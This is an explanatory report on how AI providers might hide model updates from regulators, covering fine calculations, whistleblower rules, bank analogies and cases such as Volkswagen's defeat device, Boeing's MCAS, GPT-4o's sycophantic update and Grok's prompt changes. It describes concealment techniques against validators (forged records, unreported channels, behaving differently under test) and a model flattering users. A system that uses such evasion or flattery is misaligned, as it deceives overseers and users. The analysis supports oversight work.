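Suppose a review would delay an update by 60 days, and each day of delay would cost the provider $500,000 in income. G is then $30 million. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, hiding the update is profitable even if exposure is certain, since the provider pays $1 million to keep $30 million. If the chance of exposure is 0.3, the fine and other losses must total more than $100 million to make hiding unprofitable, because 0.3 × $100 million is $30 million.

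If an exposed provider must withdraw the update and then go through the same review, L also includes the $30 million the provider tried to save. With the $1 million fine, L is $31 million, which is enough to deter the provider if exposure is certain. At p = 0.3, the average loss is only $9.3 million, so hiding still pays.

The provider's gain also depends on how long the update stays hidden. If a regulator exposes the update after 30 days and stops it immediately, the provider has gained only $15 million. A test that finds hidden updates within a week can therefore deter more than one that has the same success rate but takes a year. However, the manager who decides to hide the update may collect a bonus for this quarter's growth and leave the company before any fine arrives, so L could be close to zero for that manager.

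Nobody has measured p for hidden AI updates. It depends on what [outside tests and records](#) can establish, and on what employees do. Research on corporate fraud offers a rough comparison. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It compares former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. The former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed more of their existing frauds. A value of 0.3 is therefore plausible for an example, though an unreported model update may be easier or harder to find than false accounts.

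The condition also fills a gap in Nagaraj's analysis. In its formal game between a validator and a model's owner, the owner tries to accumulate as much undetected change as possible, but the game leaves out profits and fines. Nagaraj concludes that monitoring and inspections would push firms to openly report any economically meaningful change, "provided enforcement penalties are sufficient", and leaves the design of incentives to future work.

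### The maximum fines under current laws

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not specify whether several unreported updates count as one violation or many. A single hidden update might produce three violations: a missing transparency report, a departure from the developer's own safety framework, and a false statement about following it. At p = 0.3, the Attorney General would have to prove 100 violations, each penalized at the maximum, for the expected penalty to equal a gain of $30 million.

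The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones face no fine under SB 53 if they fail to report a substantial modification.

New York's maximum fine is higher for repeat offenders. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large frontier developers. Its fine of $1,000 a day applies to a separate filing on the developer's ownership, addresses and contacts, not to hidden updates. The office that will administer the law may add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could later require notice of smaller updates.

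Both states considered larger fines. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing, with limits of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $300 million to train, the limits would have been $30 million and $90 million. At p = 0.3, the average penalties would have been $9 million and $27 million, so even the second would have fallen just short in the example.

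The EU AI Act caps a provider's fine at a fixed sum or a share of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act's *Chapter XII*, the maximum is €15 million or 3% for a provider of a high-risk system that breaches its duties, for instance by skipping a required conformity assessment. The maximum for misleading a national authority in answer to a request is €7.5 million or 1%. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of €15 million or 3%. The same maximum applies if a provider gives the Commission misleading answers or refuses it access to a model, so blocking an evaluation does not reduce the provider's maximum fine.

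The table applies these limits to the same gain of 30 million, treating one euro as one dollar for simplicity.

| Law and breach | Maximum fine | Average fine at p = 0.3 | Chance of exposure needed for the fine alone to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 1 million | 0.3 million | Not possible |
| RAISE Act, first violation | 1 million | 0.3 million | Not possible |
| RAISE Act, later violation | 3 million | 0.9 million | Not possible |
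| EU AI Act, breach of duties, turnover of 1 billion | 30 million | 9 million | 100%, which only breaks even |
| EU AI Act, breach of duties, turnover of 10 billion | 300 million | 90 million | Above 10% |
| EU AI Act, misleading an authority, turnover of 10 billion | 100 million | 30 million | Above 30% |

The comparison makes the American laws look weaker than they are, because neither makes a developer wait for a regulator. A large developer may have to delay an update while it finishes its risk assessments, but if it would have done them anyway, reporting might cost only $200,000 in staff time. A $1 million fine then deters hiding the update at p = 0.3, because the expected fine is $300,000. The state fines can make the paperwork worthwhile, but they cannot by themselves make a company accept weeks of lost sales.

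The EU figures are also generous because they assume the maximum fine. Authorities must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, and for general-purpose models the Commission must also respect proportionality. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is only the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage, and since July 2026 this also applies to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. If the credit-model vendor is a small company with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine for a breach of duties is €1.2 million. Hiding an update to avoid a 60-day delay costing €30,000 a day would save it €1.8 million, so the fine could not deter the vendor even if it were certain to be caught.

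The July 2026 amendment also extended the 3% fine to the duties to share information along the supply chain. This will matter if the vendor builds its credit model on a larger company's language model and that company fails to share the required information. But no authority can fine a credit-model provider for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties take effect in December 2027. For general-purpose models, the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office's preferred first tool is a "technical compliance dialogue" and says it is difficult to predict how the Office will use its powers to fine.

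### Suspensions, and how to pay auditors

A regulator could also suspend the product instead of fining the provider. Suppose a provider caught hiding an update must suspend the product for N days, and each day costs it as much as a day of review would have. If p is the probability of being caught, hiding an update to avoid a 60-day review becomes unprofitable once pN exceeds 60. At p = 0.3, N must exceed 200 days. The cost per day cancels out, so the regulator does not need to know how much the product earns. However, a suspension also hurts customers, and a regulator may hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals or banks rely on.

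Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled a penalty of this kind in *Both eyes open*, using a simulated market of 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. An auditor first chooses whether to invest in good detection. Companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. An unsafe company can reach the market sooner, but must slow down if the auditor catches it. When the risk of being caught is high enough, companies that would otherwise be unsafe develop their systems safely.

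The model also shows how a government could lower p by paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour. Good auditors would deter the companies, find little to report and lose their income, leaving them no reason to keep investing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless evidence shows that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government therefore needs some way of discovering what auditors missed. These results come from a mathematical model, not from real audits, but the same problem would arise for a validator whose budget depended on how many hidden updates it found.

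### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Regulators can also offer a lower penalty to a provider that comes forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the reduction can be without weakening deterrence. In its basic model, a person gains b from a harmful act. The authority examines each person with probability p, always learns the truth from an examination, and imposes a sanction s on offenders it finds. Without self-reporting, a person commits the act if b is at least the expected sanction, ps.

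Suppose that anyone who confesses receives a smaller sanction r and avoids examination. An offender confesses if r is no more than ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, offenders face the same average sanction as before, so the same people commit the act. But they all report it, and the authority no longer spends anything on examining them.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 have released an update without the required review. Each firm has a 30% chance of being examined, and the sanction is $100 million. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 300 firms and catches about 60 offenders. If it lowers the sanction to $30 million for firms that confess, all 200 offenders come forward, and it needs to examine only 30% of the other 800, or 240 firms. The authority then learns about every unreviewed update with 60 fewer examinations.

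The reduction cannot be much larger. If confession cost only $10 million, a provider that stood to gain $20 million would release first and confess afterwards, whereas a cost of $30 million would have deterred it. The authority must also keep examining firms, because offenders confess only to avoid the expected sanction. Kaplow and Shavell show that confession has a further advantage if people dislike risk, because it replaces a possible large loss with a certain smaller one.

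The basic model leaves out the fact that confessing can bring losses the regulator doesn't control, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose a provider that is caught would pay a $20 million fine and lose another $80 million through lawsuits and lost customers. At p = 0.3, the expected loss from hiding is $30 million. If confessing would lead to $40 million in claims and lost sales, the provider stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. Keeping reports confidential for a time could help, though it would also keep customers from learning about a change that affects them.

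Current AI laws contain only part of this scheme. When national authorities set fines under the EU AI Act, they must consider, where appropriate, whether the firm reported the breach itself, how far it cooperated, and what it gained. The Act does not guarantee any particular reduction, so a provider cannot work out in advance what it would pay if it confessed. The article on fines for general-purpose models does not mention self-reporting, although the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under a code of practice. SB 53 and the RAISE Act tie penalties to severity and do not mention self-reporting either.

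### Making it cheaper to report

Regulators can also lower G by reducing review delays. If reviewing the update in the example took 5 days instead of 60, G would fall from $30 million to $2.5 million, and at p = 0.3, the losses needed for deterrence would fall from $100 million to about $8.3 million. A predetermined change plan removes the delay for the updates it covers, and simplified assessments shorten it for minor ones.

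Neither measure helps with an update that needs a full review, and both tempt providers to save time by describing a major update as a minor one, or as one that their plan allows. This is easier to defend than not reporting it at all, since the provider can claim that it honestly disagreed about how to classify the update. An auditor therefore has to check some of the updates that went through the short route, including their test results.

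Long reviews may encourage concealment, and so may a trigger that covers too many updates. Suppose a provider makes twelve routine updates a year, and each requires a review that causes a ten-day delay costing $500,000 a day. Hiding all of them would save $60 million a year, even though none was dangerous. Staff may come to see non-reporting as normal, and a serious update can then go unreported along with the harmless ones. The regulator also spends time on reports it doesn't need. In a model by Bova and colleagues, stronger deterrence can similarly slow companies for little benefit when risks are low.

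But a narrow trigger leaves more to the provider's judgement, and makes it easier to split a large update into smaller ones or call it insignificant. It would be better to separate notice from review, as the EU's bank capital rules do. An AI provider could automatically send a short notice of each new version, with a digital fingerprint of the weights and settings, and wait for a review only when the change was large.

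If each notice cost $5,000, a loss of more than about $17,000 would deter a provider from omitting one at p = 0.3. A breach would also be easier to prove, because an inspector who found a version missing from the list would not have to argue about whether it was "substantially modified". But if each notice led to press coverage, a lawsuit or weeks of questions, providers would again have a reason to leave some out.

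### How banks report risk when their capital depends on it

The best evidence on how firms behave when their own models determine their obligations comes from banks, which can hold less capital when their models estimate lower risk. Three studies compare these estimates with something the bank could not easily influence.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied Germany, where banks moved their loans to their own models in stages under the international rules known as Basel II. During the switch, one bank could have some loans under its own model and others under the older fixed rules, which let the economists compare the two. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 50 to 100 defaults per 10,000 loans. Loans made under the banks' own models also defaulted more often than those under the fixed rules, even though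 their capital requirements were lower. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

Ordinary modelling errors could explain some of the gap in Germany, especially around the financial crisis. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) reduces this problem by comparing different banks' estimates of the same borrower's default risk at the same time, using large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates. Across whole portfolios, the differences between banks reached about one percentage point. The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest rates on the loans, as one would expect if those banks had adjusted the numbers for the regulator.

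Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng examined trading instead of lending in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). Banks report a daily figure called value at risk, which their trading losses should exceed on only 1% of days. In a quarter with 63 trading days, a bank that reports accurately should expect about 0.6 breaches. The economists found that banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their equity fell, which means they had been reporting too little risk. The effect was greater at banks with larger trading operations and in periods of stress across the financial system. The expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly at a step in the Basel rules, and evidence from that step also supported the view that banks were trying to save capital.

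The studies measured biased estimates, and none found a bank secretly replacing a model. A bank can bias its estimates through a series of favourable but defensible choices, and an AI provider has similar discretion when it decides whether an update is substantial. The American and trading studies also suggest where auditors could look first, since banks biased their estimates most when they were short of capital. The equivalent AI provider might be one that is running out of money or losing customers to a faster competitor.

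The main difference between banks and AI providers is how easily an outsider can check their reports. Borrowers eventually repay or default, and trading losses appear in the accounts, so economists could compare the banks' reports with results. A provider that wrongly calls an update minor may never be checked this way, because nobody records what the old version would have answered. Supervisors also visit banks regularly and can demand their data, which few AI providers have experienced. These differences suggest that AI providers could distort their reports more freely than banks. But a bank may save capital on thousands of loans every day, while an AI provider gains little from hiding a change that would have passed a quick review.

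The German result also suggests a way to check AI providers. The banks set interest rates as if their loans were riskier than they reported. An auditor could similarly compare what an AI provider tells the regulator with what it tells customers and investors. If the sales team advertised a major improvement in the same week that the compliance team recorded a minor update, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the test results.

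### When employees speak up

Someone has to train, test and release an update, so at least a few employees usually know about a hidden one. Suppose 20 employees know that an update should have been reported, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If only five people know, it falls to about 10%. If better legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, it rises to 64% with 20 people. Real employees influence each other, so these figures only illustrate how much the chance of a leak depends on how many people know and how safe they feel.

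SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Under the second ground, a safety researcher can report that a hidden update lacks a required transparency report without having to show that the update was dangerous.

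Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee who made a report each month how the investigation is going, and pass reports to their directors and officers at least quarterly, leaving out any executive the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the developer must meet a demanding standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, to show that it would have dismissed them anyway.

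The protection doesn't cover everyone who might know about an update. An engineer who releases new versions but has no safety duties may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The legislature removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law.

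The EU's general whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to breaches of the Act. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in the European law journal eucrim, the guarantee against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026.

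People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can also write to the AI Office anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can send documents in any EU language, and the Office can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. The Office aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If a model changes weekly, the version in the complaint may have been replaced long before then, so the sender's documents could matter more than any test of the current model.

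Evidence from corporate fraud gives some idea of what to expect. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the US securities regulator (7%). But most frauds probably never come to light. If only a third do, as the three economists later estimated, employees would expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This figure combines results from two different samples, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but it is far below the 0.3 in the example.

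Financial rewards appear to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive a share of what the US government recovers from fraudulent claims, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Employees also often suffered for speaking up. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

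None of the AI laws described here rewards whistleblowers. American whistleblowers usually receive at most 30% of the money recovered. Even if California paid that share of its fine, an employee who exposed one violation could get at most $300,000. That may not be enough to persuade a well-paid AI engineer who might struggle to find another job in the industry.

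## How can an update go unreported, and what cases are known?

An update goes unreported when a provider leaves it out of the record, describes it wrongly, or changes something the record does not cover. The clearest proven cases of companies hiding their software's behavior involve cars and aircraft. The known AI cases are milder or less certain. They involve unannounced updates, changes staff made without permission, bugs, and unproven accusations.

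### Six gaps in the record

An auditor can sort unreported updates by what is wrong with the record. The table gives an example of each type from the bank's credit model, with the kind of check that would detect it.

| Gap | Example at the bank | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider labels the change minor | The vendor files a major retraining as routine maintenance | Independent review of a sample of "minor" updates and their test results |
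| The provider makes no entry | The record shows no change since validation, but the model has kept learning | Secret tests that compare the served model with the validated version |
| The entry describes a different model from the one served | The record names the approved model, but another model answers some applications | Hardware evidence that ties each answer to a recorded version, plus tests of live answers |
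| The change lies in a component that nobody logs | The weights stay the same while a new filter alters decisions | An inventory that covers every component, plus tests of the whole product |
| The system behaves differently under test | The validator's test cases get the approved treatment and real applicants do not | Tests that resemble normal use, plus a review of real decisions |
| Many small changes pass as ordinary learning | No single week's training looks important, but a year's training changes who gets a loan | Comparison with the validated version instead of last week's, plus inspections |

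A wrongly labelled update is the easiest kind to investigate, because the auditor can ask for the tests behind its entry. If an update has no entry, the first sign of it has to come from outside the record, for instance from the model's answers or an employee.

None of these gaps proves bad faith, because the vendor may believe a retraining was minor, or an engineer may forget to log a filter. To show concealment, an auditor also needs evidence of what the staff knew, which usually comes from documents and interviews.

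Nagaraj's paper of August 2026 also lists six types of concealment, but it sorts them by technique and focuses on models that keep learning. In *suppression*, the owner sends no records, which is the missing entry in the table. In *forgery*, the owner reports a compliant model while serving another, and in the *channel* type, an unreported model contributes to the answers alongside the reported one. Both leave an entry that does not match the served model. The other three types, called *noise*, *Girsanov* and *Hessian* after the mathematics involved, make a harmful drift look like the normal variation of training, so they belong with the small changes that pass as learning.

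Nagaraj proposes a check for each type and finds that two fail. The natural statistical test for the noise type measures how often the validator takes readings. The test for the Girsanov type, in which the choice of training data steers the model, detects only changes that a test of the model's answers would already find. Nagaraj relies on periodic inspections for both types instead.

Nagaraj's list has no separate type for the other gaps in the table. The paper's game models only whether an owner reports a change, so it doesn't cover an owner who reports a large change as a small one. It tracks the weights, and covers other components only by assuming that nothing alters the answers after they leave the secured hardware. It addresses special behaviour under test by requiring the validator to keep the test inputs secret.

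### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known case of a product behaving differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

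In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation alleging that Volkswagen had used software to defeat emissions tests. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* described the allegation as covering four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. The company had deliberately hidden the software from regulators, and buyers did not know about it either. But the cars already had the software when they were sold, so the case shows how a product can defeat a test and provides little evidence about hidden updates.

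The discrepancy came to light after researchers fitted cars with portable instruments and measured their exhaust on the road. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the software would have detected those too. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported that, within days of the notice, the EPA wrote to tell carmakers it would add tests designed to look for such software.

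Europe went further and made road tests part of approval. Officials had begun work on the tests before the scandal, and the tests became binding for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Because road conditions vary, the first binding rules let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, so a diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168. A test with that allowance would easily catch a car that emitted 40 times its limit, but would pass one that emitted twice its limit.

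A manufacturer can still change a car's software after the road test for approval. Since September 2020, European countries have had to test a share of the cars already on the market, and the European Commission can run its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. The Euro 7 rules, adopted in 2024, also require onboard monitors that track a car's emissions in everyday use.

For the bank's credit model, the closest equivalent to a road test is a review of decisions on real applicants. A vendor might recognise test applications and treat them differently, but if it gave every real applicant the approved model's decision, it would lose whatever it hoped to gain from the update.

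### Boeing's flight-control change

Boeing changed software after a regulator had learned how it worked, and Boeing admitted the facts. The Department of Justice (2021) set them out in an agreement over a charge of conspiracy to defraud part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. One FAA group judged whether the new 737 MAX was airworthy, and a separate group decided how much extra training pilots needed to fly it.

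Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a computer in a few hours. The stricter "Level D" generally meant time in a full-flight simulator, which would have made the plane more expensive for airlines to adopt. A Boeing pilot who dealt with the training group wrote in an email that losing Level B would cost the company "tens of millions of dollars" and that he would be blamed.

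The change concerned MCAS, part of the flight controls that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only during a sharp, high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing then expanded MCAS's speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound), adding the speeds around takeoff and landing. The company told the airworthiness staff but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016 based on the old description.

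At first, the Boeing pilots who had briefed the training group did not know about the change either. In November 2016, one of them noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The pilots' account had been an honest error until then, but it became concealment when both understood that the training group had the wrong information and chose not to correct it. The pilot who wrote the message then asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, and the group agreed. As a result, the manuals and training materials for pilots at US airlines contained nothing about MCAS.

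Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS activated on both flights, and the training group learned about its wider range only after the first crash. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion, including a fine that PBS puts at $243.6 million. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, and in 2025 the Department of Justice reached another deal to let the company avoid prosecution. By then a jury had found the pilot who sent the messages not guilty of fraud, so the account of deliberate deception rests on Boeing's admissions.

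The pilot's email also lets us roughly apply the condition under which hiding pays. If Level B was worth $50 million to Boeing, a fine of $243.6 million would deter concealment only if the chance of exposure was above about 21%. If we count the whole $2.5 billion, which includes compensation, a 2% chance would be enough. But the pilot feared being blamed for losing Level B, and a penalty that Boeing might pay years later did little to offset that fear.

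The important detail for auditors is that the change was in one FAA file but not another. Similarly, a bank could tell its capital supervisor that it had retrained a credit model while the authority that enforces fair-lending law still had a description of the old one. If all supervisors could read the same list of versions, each could at least see that its description was out of date.

### Tesla's update without a recall

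In 2021, Tesla and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), disagreed over whether a publicly known software update should have been filed as a recall. In late September, Tesla had sent the update over the internet to some cars to help Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. At the time, regulators were investigating crashes in which Teslas had steered into parked vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

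In a letter to Tesla on 12 October, NHTSA (2021) explained that a carmaker must file a recall notice within five working days of when it knew or should have known about a safety defect, even if it fixes the defect with an update over the internet. The agency asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons were.

The letter contains no finding that Tesla broke the law and no suggestion that it hid the update from owners. Tesla should have filed a recall notice if the update repaired a dangerous defect, but not if it merely improved the cars. With a notice, the agency could have checked whether the repair worked.

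NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. An AI regulator could ask a similar question to check whether a provider has labeled an update correctly. If the credit-model vendor called an update routine, the regulator could ask which complaints had prompted it and how the old and new versions would each decide the applications in those complaints. To answer, the vendor would need to have kept the old version with its prompt and settings.

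The same problem came up again two and a half years later. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, into whether the repair was adequate, after further crashes and its own preliminary tests raised concerns. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out other updates that appeared to address the same issues without including them in the recall. When a company splits a repair this way, a regulator may assess only the part the company chose to report.

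### OpenAI's unannounced update to GPT-4o

Most public information about hidden or unannounced changes to AI models comes from the companies that made the changes. Their accounts are good evidence of what went wrong technically, but weaker evidence that it was unintentional.

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Users therefore had little warning that ChatGPT might validate their doubts or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI does not mention a regulator. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in 2026, so neither required a report at the time.

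By OpenAI's account, the harmful behaviour was an error. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

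This is a problem for any review trigger that depends on what the provider expects an update to do. OpenAI called the update subtle because it did not know the effect, and an honest provider could have made the same mistake. Testing each change separately would not have solved this either, since the trouble seems to have come from the combination of changes.

The episode was also brief. On Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, a ChatGPT user could have used the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different prompt, all under the name GPT-4o. A validator who tested the service every Wednesday would have tested only the old model. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations.

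### Grok's system prompt

Twice in 2025, xAI blamed an employee for changing the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said an employee had added the line without asking, and the company removed it.

In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and bypassed the company's review process. It began publishing Grok's prompts, and promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

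In both cases, users received a changed product without notice. If xAI's account is right, the employees also hid the changes from the people who should have approved them, and the company could not have reported an update it didn't know about. But the claim that they acted without permission rests on xAI's word. xAI is not known to have owed a regulator a report in either case.

A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong with Grok. The prompt needed its own version history, a rule that no one could change it alone, and an alarm if the live text differed from the approved text. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they have to trust that it is the one in use.

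### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic says it told users | What went wrong |
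|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to give faster answers | 4 March to 7 April | Explained the change in the product | Users preferred better answers to faster ones |
| Removal of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour or more | 26 March to 10 April | No announcement mentioned | A bug removed reasoning on every later turn instead of once |
| System prompt line that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | No announcement mentioned | A broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance |

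Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, disclosed the change, and later regretted it. The bug was unintentional. Anthropic also added the prompt line deliberately, but had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and it does not suggest in its account that it owed a regulator a report about any of the three.

None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. An auditor who tested Claude only through the API would have missed them, while people using Claude Code received worse answers. For the same reason, the bank's validator should test the product loan officers use, even if the vendor offers a more convenient connection for testing.

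Anthropic took weeks to explain the complaints, even with full access to its own systems. It began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor tests reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. An unrelated display change also hid the bug in most sessions. An outsider with less access would probably have taken longer, and could easily have mistaken the bug for a secret update to the weights.

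Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit. This should help with deliberate changes, but a bug that alters what the model reads, as this one did, may not appear on a list of planned updates.

### The Midas Project's allegations under SB 53

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 several times. Its February 2026 accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without the special safeguards its safety framework calls for when a model has high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. These safeguards are meant to prevent models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the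 framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

In that report, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity but was treating it as High as a precaution. As one of the resulting safeguards, automated monitors send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. An auditor who did not know this could notice that a different model was answering and suspect concealment, although OpenAI documents the practice openly.

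The September allegations concern a newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework sets risk tiers from one to three for cyber offence, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

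OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the new framework as explaining how its practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human oversight.

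Anyone can check whether the published documents contain the tiers, but a private group's complaint cannot settle whether leaving them out broke the law. OpenAI announced all of these models publicly, and the Midas Project accuses it of omitting safeguards and risk assessments, not of hiding an update.

### Has any authority found that an AI provider hid an update?

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have found that an AI provider concealed a model update. The closest official action among these cases is a lawsuit against OpenAI, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in November in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, and alleges that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety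 claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A court could find that OpenAI misled the public about safety without finding that it had hidden an update.

The lack of a finding is weak evidence that providers report everything. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the EU's rules are only partly in force. Users also helped expose the problems with GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Code, because the answers became noticeably strange or worse. They would be much less likely to notice a credit model that refused a few more self-employed applicants each month.

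To prove concealment, an authority would have to show that the model changed, that a rule required the provider to report the change, and that the provider knew the report was missing or false. In the 737 MAX case, tests could have revealed that MCAS worked at low speed, but prosecutors needed the pilots' messages to show that Boeing's staff knew the training group had been misinformed.

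## Can outsiders detect a hidden update from the model's answers?

Outsiders can often tell that a model has changed by asking it the same questions at two different times and comparing the answers. With a few hundred queries, usually costing less than a dollar, published tests can catch a provider that has swapped in a different model or retrained the old one heavily. The tests often miss smaller changes, and harmless technical changes can trigger them. They work much less well if the provider recognises the test questions. Even a clear result shows only that the answers have changed, so the auditor needs other evidence to learn what the provider did.

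### How a canary test works

The simplest method uses a *canary set*, a secret set of test inputs whose answers under the validated version the auditor already has. For the bank's credit model, the set might consist of several hundred invented loan applications. The validator uses it in four steps:

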